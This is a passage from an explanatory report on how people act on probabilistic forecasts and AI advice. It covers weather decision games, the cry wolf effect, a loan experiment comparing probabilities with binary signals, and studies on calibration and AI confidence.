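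Over 61 days, participants who saw only a best guess of the snowfall lost about 12 points more than perfect play would have, compared with about 7 for those who also saw the probabilities. Han found that this benefit did not differ significantly between two and three options. With two options, participants took too much risk on 26% of the days when that error was possible, and too little on 16% of the days when they could have been too cautious. With three, they were more often too cautious (37% of such days) than too bold (29%). Adding an option therefore changed the point at which people acted, although the threshold for closing stayed at 25%.

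The wording of the buttons may explain some of the remaining errors. The caption for "Close" was "I think snow accumulation will be 6 inches or more". The probability of that much snow never exceeded 43%, so a participant who took the caption literally would never have closed a school, though closing was the better choice on 20 of the days. Like a verdict, the caption described the more likely outcome rather than the cheaper action. Showing a probability is less useful when the button's wording implies a 50% threshold.

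### When the right choice is the unusual one

Grounds's and Han's games both had a low threshold, while Bolton and Katok tested a low and a high one. In each round of Bolton and Katok's game, avoiding a possible loss of 100 tokens cost half of the players 25 tokens and the other half 75, so the threshold was 25% or 75%.

All 240 students knew that the chance of a loss would average 50% over the whole game. Without any further information, the better choice was therefore to pay when paying cost 25 and to take the risk when it cost 75. This was the usual choice. The opposite choice was the exception, and it was better only when the probability in that round lay on the other side of the threshold. (Bolton and Katok call these the "status quo" and "siren" actions.)

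At each cost, one group of 30 saw no forecast, one saw the probability of a loss in that round, one saw a recommendation to pay or take the risk, and one saw both. The researchers told players that following the recommendation would earn the most money on average, but did not explain how they had derived it. The table shows how often players made the better choice.

| Better choice in the round | No forecast | Probability | Recommendation | Both |
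|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 25, usual choice (pay) | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| Cost 25, exception (take the risk) | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| Cost 75, usual choice (take the risk) | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| Cost 75, exception (pay) | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |

Recommendations worked better than probabilities when they confirmed the usual choice, but probabilities worked better, and by a much larger margin, when the exception was right. All four differences were statistically significant. Players who saw both did nearly as well in each case as those who saw only the better format.

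Bolton and Katok conclude that the probability matters most when a forecast calls for an exception to the usual choice. Someone watching for rare faults would be in that position, because they usually do nothing and an alarm calls for them to act. In the game, though, the overall difference was slight. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the exception was right in only a quarter of the rounds. When the cost was 25, players would then have made the better choice in about 82% of all rounds with the probability alone, 83% with the recommendation alone and 85% with both. When the cost was 75, they would have done so in about 83%, 80% and 83%.

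These percentages also weight all errors equally. When the cost was 75 tokens, paying at a probability of 70% lost an average of 5 tokens compared with not paying, while paying at 5% lost 70. Players who saw the probability could tell these rounds apart, but those who distrusted a recommendation shown alone were as likely to reject it at 5% as at 70%. Bolton and Katok counted correct choices and did not compare the formats by expected cost, so showing the probability may have helped more than the table suggests.

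Players who saw probabilities may have used a threshold too close to 50%. A player who used exactly 50%, whatever the cost, would have made every exception correctly, because the exceptions lay below 25% or above 75%. All of that player's errors would have been on the usual choice, at probabilities between 50% and the true threshold. The players who saw probabilities showed this pattern to a small degree, handling the exceptions well and making more errors on the usual choice. If each group had used a single sharp threshold, its errors on the usual choice would put that threshold at about 41% instead of 25% in one group and about 61% instead of 75% in the other.

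Both lines are too close to 50%. Risk aversion can't explain this, because it would make players pay too readily at either cost, and the players who could pay 25 didn't pay readily enough. But the percentages alone can't prove that people were drawn to 50%, because some errors may have been careless ones at probabilities far from the threshold. The instructions also said that the average chance of a loss was 50%, which may have led players to ask whether a round was riskier than usual instead of whether it was risky enough to justify the cost.

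### The "cry wolf" effect

People may stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. Grounds notes that only 42% of residents interviewed after Hurricanes Andrew and Hugo had obeyed the order to evacuate. But people stay at home for many reasons, and we can't tell from this figure how much earlier false alarms contributed.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used the salting game to study how false alarms affect people's choices. Players saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers were concerned that excellent early forecasts had failed to prevent heavy loss of life because the public too often didn't take warnings seriously. Grounds reports that, in this research, people followed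 the advice more often when it came with a probability.

Bolton and Katok think the effect explains why recommendations did badly on the exceptions. They compared each player's next choice with the number of forecasts that had already turned out wrong for that player. Their estimates imply that each wrong forecast cut the odds of correctly choosing the exception by about 9% when players saw only a recommendation, and by about 5% when they saw the probability, with or without a recommendation. Practice, however, gradually improved their choices.

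The number of wrong forecasts grows as the game goes on, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effects of boredom or practice. But the computer drew the losses separately for each player, so some had more bad luck than others by the same round. Bolton and Katok repeated the analysis with the average number of errors per round and reached the same conclusion.

Bolton and Katok counted a forecast as wrong whenever the choice it favoured turned out worse. Their count therefore includes misses as well as false alarms, so "cry wolf" is not quite the right name for what they measured. When paying cost 75, most of the errors must have been misses, in which the player took the risk as advised and lost. Yet the effect was somewhat stronger at that cost than at 25, so it seems that any visible error can damage a forecast's credibility. Bolton and Katok suggest that people then ignore the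 forecast and do what they would have done without one. That would explain why errors made players less likely to choose the exception but no less likely to make the usual choice.

A probability offers some protection because it shows that errors will sometimes happen. A player who sees an 80% chance of a loss, pays and then suffers no loss can remember that this happens one time in five. A recommendation to pay does not show this. Even so, the effect still occurred when the probability was on the screen, and adding a recommendation made no significant difference to it.

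### Explaining the rule behind the advice

Bolton and Katok's second study comes closest to testing a threshold display. It used only the cost of 75, and all 118 students saw a recommendation. About half of them also saw the probability. Within each half, one group's instructions also explained that the recommendation was to pay whenever the probability of a loss multiplied by 100 exceeded the cost. Students in those groups could easily work out that the threshold was 75%.

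Two groups of 30 players saw both the probability and the recommendation, but only one group knew the rule. Their choices did not differ significantly, either when it was better to pay (p = 0.28) or when it was better to take the risk (p = 0.56). Explaining the rule also made no significant difference to players who did not see the probability. Whether or not players knew the rule, adding the probability to a recommendation led them to pay more often when that was the better choice, as in the first study, but to take the risk less often when that was better.

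One result, however, is weak evidence that the explanation helped. With a threshold of 75%, the average probability in the rounds where a player takes the risk should be about 37.5%. Among players who saw the probability but not the explanation, the average was significantly lower, so they were too cautious. Among those who saw both, it was not significantly different from 37.5%. The evidence is weak because Bolton and Katok don't report a direct test of the difference between the two groups.

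Giving players either the explanation or the probability along with the recommendation reduced the cry wolf effect, but giving them both worked no better than giving them one.

Printing the threshold may still help, despite this result. The players heard the rule only once, before the first round, and as a formula rather than a number on the screen. The comparison group could also work out the threshold without any explanation, because it stayed the same for all 100 rounds. A player who saw "take the risk" at 72% and "pay" at 78% would know that it was somewhere between the two. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

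A threshold display can help more when people see no recommendation or when the threshold changes. Both were true for the students in Roulston and colleagues' third group, who had the probability and the costs, received no advice, and faced a threshold that changed with the day of the week. To settle whether the display helps, an experiment would need a group that saw the probability with the threshold printed beside it and no recommendation. Neither this experiment nor those of Grounds, Han, and Bolton and Katok included such a group.

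## Is it better to hide the number and show only which side of the line a case falls on?

In the weather games, players who saw a probability mostly did at least as well as those who saw only a recommendation. But Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) report in *Calibrated Coarsening* that people who work in lending decided better when they saw only whether an applicant's score was above 50% than when they saw the score itself. This is surprising, because anyone who knows the score can see which side of 50% it is on.

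Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that hiding the number can help only people who use it incorrectly.

### How less information can lead to a better choice

Suppose the leak detector gives only three readings, 2%, 12% and 60%, equally often. The decision threshold is still 10%, so the owner should wait at 2% and call the plumber at 12% and 60%. But this owner thinks 12% is too small to worry about, and calls only when the chance of a leak seems to be above 30%.

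| Reading | Right choice | Owner sees the number | Owner sees only the side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Call off, wait | Waits | "Below 10%": waits |
| 12% | Call | Waits | "Above 10%": calls |
| 60% | Call | Calls | "Above 10%": calls |

An owner who sees "Above 10%" knows that the reading is either 12% or 60%, an average of 36%. That is more than the 30% this owner requires before calling, so the owner calls at either reading. Hiding the number saves 20 on average whenever the reading is 12%.

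It can also backfire. An owner who calls only above 50% would think 36% too low and would wait after every "Above 10%" message. With the number on the screen, this owner would at least have called at 60%, and waiting there loses 500 on average. The designer would have to raise the cut-off for this owner to, say, 40%, so that the message covered only the 60% reading. The owner would then do as well as with the number, but no better. (With many possible readings there is a little to gain, because a cut-off slightly below 50% can still leave the average above 50%.)

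Dreyfuss and Hoong prove more generally that some binary signal always beats showing the number if the designer knows how an operator misreads scores and what the operator thinks of the case. They assume that people treat a higher score as stronger evidence, and that they interpret a message covering several scores as some average of those scores.

Designers rarely know what an operator thinks of each case. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that when they don't know, the best cut-off for a binary signal is close to the decision threshold for someone who has only the score. This holds if a small change in the cut-off hardly affects who follows the signal, and if the cases in which people follow it resemble the rest. They do not prove that a signal with this cut-off works better than showing the number, so they ran an experiment.

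A designer could also show an altered number instead of hiding it. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a loan manager who treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. An algorithm that has learned this can display 94% for an applicant whose chance is 80%, and the manager will treat it as 80%. But the displayed number is false, whereas a binary signal is accurate even though it leaves out information. A manager who keeps records will eventually notice that only 80% of the applicants shown as 94% repay.

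### The experiment with loan specialists

In October and November 2024, 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years in lending completed the experiment. They judged real past applications to the lender Home Credit, and the researchers knew whether each applicant had repaid on time. Each application listed the loan size, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in the job. An AI model trained on about 300,000 applicants had also used all of this information.

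Participants earned 10 cents for approving an applicant who repaid or denying one who did not. Both errors therefore cost the same, so the decision threshold was 50%. Each participant decided ten applications with each of five displays, in random order. One display showed only the application, and another added the AI's estimated probability of repayment. The other three added a sentence stating whether the AI score was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. No display showed the probability with a line beside it, so the experiment did not test a threshold display.

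| What the AI added to the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Participants did 4 percentage points better with the 50% signal than with the probability, and 6 points better than with no AI. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that the signal would do best. Participants also decided about 7% faster with the signal than with the probability, taking 42.6 seconds per application.

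The size of the gain is uncertain. The displays came with different applications, some harder than others. When Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for this, the gain over showing the probability fell to 2.9 points, and by a rough calculation, the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 5 points. Among the 96 participants who came through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted gain was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

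The other two cut-offs gave about the same accuracy as no AI. With the 30% cut-off, an applicant who scores 35% gets a "yes", although the specialist should deny them. With the 70% cut-off, an applicant who scores 65% gets a "no", although the specialist should approve them. So a manufacturer who hides the number and sets the cut-off in the wrong place may remove most of the system's value.

Even with the 50% signal, people could have done much better. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the signal would have been right 82% of the time. Meyer and Kuchar describe similar results from earlier experiments on binary alerts, in which people adjusted their own judgement too little and did worse than a fully automatic system would have.

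### What the specialists were getting wrong

Participants also gave their own estimate of the chance that each applicant would repay. Most used the right threshold, approving when their estimate was above 50% and denying when it was below. Their mistakes came from the estimates, because they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. The AI had already used that evidence, so they were counting it twice, like the owner who doubles the odds of a leak because of a damp patch that the detector has already measured.

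By the pooling argument, a binary signal should help most when the score is only moderately high or low, and it did. When the AI score was between 34% and 66%, participants were right 66% of the time with the 50% signal, 58% with the probability and 61% with no AI. A specialist who disliked an application could easily dismiss a score of 55%, but "above 50%" was harder to dismiss because the score might have been 95%.

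Another result suggests that hiding the number helps people who give the AI too little weight. Participants estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector had rejected it, and again after an equally accurate AI had rejected it. The 36 participants who trusted the AI most relative to the human did 2.7 points better with the probability than with the 50% signal, but this difference was not significant. The other 113 did 4.4 points worse with the probability. The paper reports the contrast between the groups as highly significant, although the margins of error within each group suggest that it is borderline.

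People sometimes give a simplified signal less weight. *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, by Pu, Abel and Carpenter, reports an experiment in which hiring managers relied less on candidates' grades when the grading scale was coarser. This was sensible, because a coarser grade is less informative. A designer therefore cannot assume that operators will follow a signal more closely just because it is simpler.

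### Preferences and personal cut-offs

For two further decisions at the end of the experiment, 69 participants chose to see the probability, 45 chose a binary signal and 35 chose no AI. On average, those who chose the binary signal were willing to give up 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus for it. That is far more than the 0.6 cents per decision that an improvement of 6 percentage points over no AI is worth. The offers show that these people liked the signal, but are weak evidence of how much it helped them.

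Participants could also choose the cut-off for their binary signal, and many chose one above 50%, although the 70% signal had produced the lowest accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that lenders learn to look for clearly good applicants. A high cut-off may make sense for a real bank, which can lose more on an unpaid loan than it earns on a good one, but not under the experiment's payments.

The specialists differed in how they responded to each display, so Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model to predict the best cut-off for each of them. Under the model's assignments, 55% of the specialists would keep the 50% signal, 30% would move to the 70% signal and 15% to the 30% signal. The model predicted that these changes would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, but nobody observed this gain. The same model chose the cut-offs and predicted their benefit, and it had only ten decisions per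 person for each display.

Hoong and Dreyfuss registered a second experiment to test the prediction (*Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, 2025). They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan staff, observe them in a first stage, and then give half of them personal cut-offs. A quarter would get the general 50% signal, and the rest would get one of the displays that had worked best in the first stage. The experiment was due to end in June 2025. The registry entry, last updated on 31 May 2025, contains no results, and the July paper describes the test as still under way. Ruru Hoong's MIT Sloan faculty page lists a later version from September 2025.

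### When the operator can pay for a closer look

The loan specialists could only approve or deny, but some operators can also pay for a further check. For them, the most useful message may be whether to check first, rather than which side of the decision threshold the case falls on. In the earlier example with the listening device, readings of 8% and 12% are on opposite sides of the 10% threshold, but the owner should hire the device at both. The owner would decide just as well if the display showed only "Check first" for both readings.

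In *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, Yang (2025) studies a harder case, in which the operator pays to start a review but shares the losses from wrong decisions with the company that provides the algorithm. Yang finds that the provider's best advice is built around the probabilities at which the operator starts or stops paying for review. This advice can group cases from both sides of the threshold for immediate action and can lead the operator to review the wrong cases.

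An invented version of the leak example shows one way this could happen. An insurer runs the detector and pays half the cost of every wrong decision, but the owner alone pays 20 to hire the listening device. Readings of 2% and 12% are equally common. An owner who sees the numbers will hire the device at 12% but not at 2%. If the insurer shows the same message for both, the owner knows only that the risk is 7% on average, which is high enough to make the device worth hiring, so the owner hires it every time. When the reading is 2%, this saves the insurer about 3 on average but costs the owner about 17.

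Neither the owner in this example nor the operators in Yang's model make a mistake, yet Yang finds that the operator and the algorithm together can do worse than the better of the two alone. The distortion is smaller when the operator bears more of the loss. The example suggests why, since an insurer that paid nothing for wrong decisions would have no reason to steer the owner towards the device.

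*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) proves a more reassuring result for problems with two possible states, such as leak or no leak. If operators can buy further information, an AI signal never makes their decisions worse on average. But this result doesn't count what they spend on that information, and it assumes that a little information costs only a little, whereas Yang's reviews have a start-up cost. It also compares having the signal with not having it, rather than with letting the AI decide alone. In the insurer example, the owner's decisions do become more accurate, but the improvement is worth less than the price of the device.

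### Why the loan result differs from the weather games

The loan experiment differed from the weather games in several ways, so any explanation of the contrast is partly inference. The most plausible one is the position of the threshold. In the loan experiment it was 50%, which is where people tend to put it anyway, so the loan specialists had the right threshold and their errors came from their estimates. The weather players saw the right probability on the screen but often used a threshold too close to 50%.

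A binary signal suits the first problem better. About 85% of the loan applicants with AI scores above 66% repaid, so a "yes" was strong evidence that the specialist should approve. In Grounds's salting game, the chance of freezing averaged only about 30% on the nights when salting was right. A message that the risk was above 17% would not have persuaded a player who wanted at least a 40% chance of freezing before salting. Nobody has tested this explanation by repeating the loan experiment with unequal payments.

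The effect may also depend on what people would normally choose. Bolton and Katok found that recommendations worked better than probabilities when the recommendations confirmed that choice. Approving was the better choice for a specialist with no information, and the 50% signal helped mainly because specialists turned down fewer good applicants.

Neither the weather players nor the loan specialists had useful private information, so that cannot explain the difference. But the application may have distracted the specialists because it seemed to contain new information, and the weather players had nothing similar. This explanation fits the errors in the specialists' estimates, but it fits less well with another comparison. Participants who thought they knew less than the AI gained 3.8 points from seeing the 50% signal instead of the probability, while the others gained 2.0 points, though this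 gap could easily be due to chance.

When operators have useful private information, hiding the number can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the detector gives readings of 2% and 8% equally often, and the owner finds the damp patch that doubles the odds of a leak. An owner who sees the number should call at 8%, as before, but wait at 2%, where the risk rises only to about 4%. For an owner who sees only "Below 10%", the best starting estimate is the average of 5%, which the patch raises to just under 10%. This owner waits both times, which is a mistake whenever the reading was 8%.

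Hiding the number is safest when the operator knows nothing that the AI doesn't, but then the operator adds nothing to the decision. The specialists would have earned more if the AI had decided for them. Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that lenders often keep a person in charge for legal reasons, whether or not that person improves the decisions. They also plan an experiment in which participants have information that the AI lacks, such as an interview with the applicant.

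Feedback could also have played a part. In Bolton and Katok's game, players saw the forecast fail and became less willing to follow it. Dreyfuss and Hoong told participants how they had done in the practice round, but describe no feedback on individual loans after that. A specialist who never saw a "yes" applicant default had less reason to stop trusting the signal. This is also an inference, since neither experiment compared people with and without feedback.

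The participants' profession seems less important. Specialists with less experience gained 4.0 points more with the 50% signal than with the probability, and those with more experience gained 2.1 more, so experience does not seem to explain why the signal worked, although this difference too may be due to chance. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that simplifying the AI's output did not help in a fact-checking experiment that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran with ordinary online participants. But the task was different as well as the people, and someone checking a claim may know things about it that the AI does not.

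Showing the number together with the line may keep some of the benefit of a binary signal. *Coarse categories in a complex world* (Graeber, Roth and Sammon) studies the idea that people who face a hard decision rely more on simple categories and pay less attention to differences within them. If this is right, a specialist who sees "55%, above the 50% line" may treat the case much like any other above the line, while a specialist with useful private information can still see that it was close. Most of the loan specialists already acted at 50%, so the line would have to work by getting them to give the AI's score more weight, rather than by telling them where the threshold was.

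## Does the probability have to be accurate, and do people read it as stated?

A line at 10% helps only if the probability shown falls on the correct side of it. If 15 in 100 of the leak detector's 8% readings are leaks, as in the earlier example, the owner waits and loses 50 on average. A larger error can be harmless if it doesn't change the decision. If 75 in 100 of the 60% readings are leaks, the owner calls the plumber whether the display shows 60% or 75%.

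| Number shown | True chance | Choice suggested by the 10% line | Better choice | Average loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | Wait | Wait | 0 |
| 8% | 15% | Wait | Call | 50 |
| 12% | 7% | Call | Wait | 30 |
| 60% | 75% | Call | Call | 0 |

Engineers often summarise calibration with a single figure, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, weighted by how often each probability comes up. This figure can be misleading for a threshold display. If a tenth of the detector's readings are 60% when they should be 75%, and the rest are accurate, the error is 1.5 percentage points and costs nothing. If a tenth are 8% when they should be 15%, the error is only 0.7 points but costs an average of 5 per reading. A buyer should therefore ask how accurate the probabilities are near the threshold.

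A calibrated number is also not necessarily useful. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, points out that a system which ignores its data and always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated. Suppose nine homes in ten have a 1% risk of a leak and the tenth has a 61% risk. A detector that showed 7% for all of them would be calibrated, because 7 in 100 of these homes leak. But no owner would call, and waiting in the 61% homes loses 510 on average.

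### How much weight people give a stated probability

An owner may see an accurate 8% and still react as if it were higher. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A standard formula for the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The number γ sets the strength of the distortion, and there is none when γ is 1. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, which comes from a survey of people in the United States. With this value, a probability of 8% has a weight of about 14%, 50% about 46%, and 90% about 79%.

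Nizri and colleagues tried to cancel the distortion by reversing the formula, the same idea as showing the loan manager 94% for a true 80%. An exact reversal would turn 80% into about 91%, but their approximation turns 80% into about 94% and 12% into about 6%.

The researchers tested the idea on 325 American online workers, each of whom saw 20 cases with one of five displays. Four of the displays showed a neural network's raw probabilities, calibrated probabilities, an adjusted version of the raw ones, and an adjusted version of the calibrated ones. The fifth was a control that showed the same kind of numbers as the adjusted calibrated display, but the researchers drew the outcomes at random.

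In the rain experiment, 30 people per display saw only the forecast and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 35 people per display rated an application, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then change their rating. After each case, participants in both experiments learned the outcome and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

Calibration made the numbers much more accurate, cutting the average gap from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. But participants' ratings correlated about as strongly with the calibrated numbers as with the raw ones, slightly more for rain and slightly less for loans. In both experiments, the adjusted calibrated numbers produced a significantly higher correlation than the unadjusted numbers, whether raw or calibrated. For loans, they were not significantly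 better than the adjusted raw numbers.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four genuine displays, and only the control got lower ratings. Ratings also did not change significantly between the first case and the last. In a conference summary of the work, Nizri and colleagues conclude that the adjustment helps both people who rely entirely on the system and people who use it as a second opinion.

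Calibration may still matter for decisions despite these results, because a correlation can't show whether people act at the right point. If owners' willingness to call rose in exact proportion to the reading, the correlation would be perfect even if every 8% should have been 15%, and the owners might still wait when they should call. The researchers in the loan experiment compared the displays by trust and correlation, but they could also have compared them by earnings, since the experiment paid up to 10 cents for a good decision and took away as much for a bad one.

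The higher correlation may also be partly statistical. The adjustment pushes most numbers towards 0 or 100%, and a wider spread of predictions tends to raise a correlation even when people respond in the same way. The control had the same spread and a lower correlation, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because its participants kept seeing the forecasts fail and had good reason to ignore them.

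### An adjusted number beside an unadjusted line

An adjusted number no longer fits a threshold based on costs. If the leak detector used this adjustment, a true 12% risk would appear as 6%, below the 10% line, and the owner would wait. The owner would also wrongly wait at every other true risk between 10% and about 17%. At 16%, the mistake would cost 60 on average.

The designer could also move the line, from 10% to about 4.5%, so that the comparison gives the right answer again. But a label such as "A visit pays above 4.5%" would be false, and an owner whose cousin charges 60 could no longer calculate their own threshold by dividing 60 by 1,000.

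A threshold display may not need the adjustment. An owner who gives 12% the weight of 19% will give 10% the weight of about 17%, so 12% still looks larger. The distortion changes how large the probabilities seem but keeps their order, which is all an owner needs to compare a probability with a threshold. This is an inference from the formula, because Nizri and colleagues did not show anyone a threshold.

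Probability weighting also does not explain the mistakes in Bolton and Katok's game. Players who weighted probabilities this way, but otherwise minimised their expected cost, would have started paying at about 19% when the true threshold was 25%, and at about 87% when it was 75%. The actual players' errors were in the opposite direction both times, consistent with thresholds of about 41% and 61%. Lowering the small probabilities and raising the large ones to offset this weighting would probably have made their decisions worse.

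### Overstated and understated confidence

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), an earlier study, suggested that inaccurate numbers can help. Participants answered questions such as which of two cities a photo showed, saw the AI's advice as a mark on a sliding scale between the two answers, and could then revise their response. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated. People changed their response only about half of the time, although the advice was usually better than their own first answer.

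The researchers built a statistical model of when people revise their answers and by how much, and used it to find the stated confidence that would lead to the best final answers. The resulting AI overstated its confidence. They then tested the altered advice on new participants in the United States, 50 for each of four tasks, and final accuracy rose in nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with 100 people in Britain, it rose by 8.5 percentage points for dating paintings and 1.7 for identifying cities.

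*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite with a similar task. In the first experiment, 126 participants identified cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60% for a third of them, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. In the second, the researchers told another 126 participants at the start whether the AI's stated confidence was too low, accurate or too high, and gave them feedback during ten practice photos. The table shows how much the AI's advice raised participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

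| Average stated confidence | No explanation | Explanation and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate on average) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Without the explanation, most participants took the stated confidence at face value. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that the stated confidence was off. They followed the overconfident AI too often when it was wrong and rejected too much of the underconfident AI's good advice. With the explanation, about three quarters recognised the problem, but the AI's advice helped them hardly any more than without it.

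The two studies can both be right, because overstating confidence makes people follow an AI more often, which helps most when the AI is much better than they are. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, the advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% of the time. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time, only slightly better than the 65% for people working alone. Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation, since the predicted gain from overstating confidence shrank from 3.1 points to 0.7 when the accuracy of the advice fell from 85% to 75%.

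Both studies rewarded or measured correct answers, so a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. Overstating confidence is riskier when the decision threshold is far from 50%. Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula moves every probability away from 50%, which preserves the more likely answer but can move a probability across a different decision threshold. One of their illustrative settings never shows less than 73% confidence in the more likely answer. With that setting and no other change, a 20% risk of a leak would appear as about 8%. The owner would still correctly see that a leak was unlikely, but would wait when a call was worthwhile.

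Li and colleagues' study also used a weak form of calibration. Their "accurate" AI's average confidence matched its overall accuracy, but the researchers did not ensure that, for example, answers given with 60% confidence were right 60% of the time. A threshold display needs confidence to match accuracy at each level, at least near the threshold.

### How a calibrated number can mislead someone with private information

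Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give another reason why calibrated confidence may help less than expected. A probability can be accurate across all cases but wrong for the cases in which the operator feels calm or worried. Suppose many of the leak detector's 25% readings come from washing machines in use, and owners who can hear one tend to feel calm. The detector gives 100 readings of 15% and 100 of 25%.

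| Reading | Calm owners | Worried owners | All owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 leaks in 50 homes (12%) | 9 leaks in 50 homes (18%) | 15% |
| 25% | 2 leaks in 50 homes (4%) | 23 leaks in 50 homes (46%) | 25% |

The readings are perfectly calibrated, and worried owners are right to be more worried. Yet calm owners should call the plumber at 15% and wait at 25%. Few would discover this, because calling only at the lower reading seems absurd. An owner who follows the 10% threshold and calls at both readings spends an extra 60 on average at 25%.

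Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision rule monotone if a person who decides to act under it would still act if their own confidence or the AI's were higher. They argue that rational people follow such rules, but prove that in some situations no monotone rule is optimal, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated.

Their remedy is to align the AI's confidence with the person's. This means that if both are at least as confident of the event in one group of cases as in another, the event must be at least as common in the first group. The leak example breaks this condition because, among calm owners, leaks are less common at 25% than at 15%. Some monotone rule is optimal when the condition holds, and the best monotone rule is still close to optimal when the condition fails slightly.

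One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the operator's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The owner would first report feeling calm or worried, and the detector would then show a calm owner 12% or 4% instead of 15% or 25%. The 10% line would be right for both. The owner must not adjust the number again for feeling calm, because the displayed number already reflects it.

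The argument is weaker when operators know why they disagree with the system, because the proof applies to people who combine the AI's confidence only with how sure they feel. For example, an owner who knows that washing machines disturb the detector can ignore a high reading on laundry day.

In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that under perfect alignment the best rule is a threshold on the AI's confidence that depends on the person's own confidence, so different people may need different lines. For example, an owner who has found the damp patch that doubles the odds should call when the reading is above about 5%. A detector could print a second line for such owners.

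They also show that alignment makes the best rule easier to learn from experience. With four levels of personal confidence and 100 possible readings, an operator has to learn only four cut-offs under alignment, but might otherwise have to learn the right action for each of 400 combinations.

### Experiments on alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for evidence in 15,063 answers from the same tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. Alignment was nearly perfect for the city photos and worse for the other three tasks. The city task was also the only one in which people with AI advice did better than the AI alone, though by a tiny margin. This is weak evidence because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways, and the researchers also urge caution.

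They then ran an experiment, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red and could change their guess. They played 24 rounds, winning a point for each correct guess and losing one for each wrong guess, so the threshold for guessing red was 50%.

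The study recruited 703 people, about 100 for each of four versions of the game and 302 to provide data for adjusting the AI. In three versions the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In the version with the worst alignment, they showed misleading cards that pulled the participant's estimate towards the AI's, even though the true share of red cards lay on the other side of it. Participants in this version whose first guess was wrong were at least 15 percentage points less likely to switch to the better colour than those in the two versions with better alignment.

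This difference is hard to attribute to alignment alone, because the choice of cards also changed what participants knew and how often the AI disagreed with them. The fourth version isolated alignment better by keeping the misleading cards and recalibrating the AI's estimates for each level of participants' confidence. The largest violation of alignment fell from 20 percentage points to 12, and participants chose the better colour about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. So realigning a calibrated AI seems to help, though only slightly in this game.

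### Learning to judge without the AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tests whether seeing an AI's probabilities improves the judgements people make later, when the AI's number is no longer on the screen. In the experiment, 300 online participants without medical training estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are immature cells that can be a sign of cancer.

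Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, and after each judgement they saw the prediction of an AI that was about 94% accurate. A third of the participants saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another third saw calibrated probabilities, most of which were close to 0 or 100%, and the rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Finally, all participants judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback.

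Of the three groups, only the one shown overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between the probabilities its participants stated and the observed frequencies shrank from roughly 25 percentage points to 20 (a standard measure of calibration error, which squares this gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041). Participants had begun by giving far too many answers close to 0 or 100%, and the overcautious AI showed them less extreme probabilities.

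The participants became less certain overall, but did not learn which cells they should be more certain about. All three groups classified about 3 or 4 more cells in 100 correctly at the end than at the start, with no clear difference between the groups. The result is therefore evidence about training people's judgement, not about whether an overcautious number helps someone decide about the cell in front of them.

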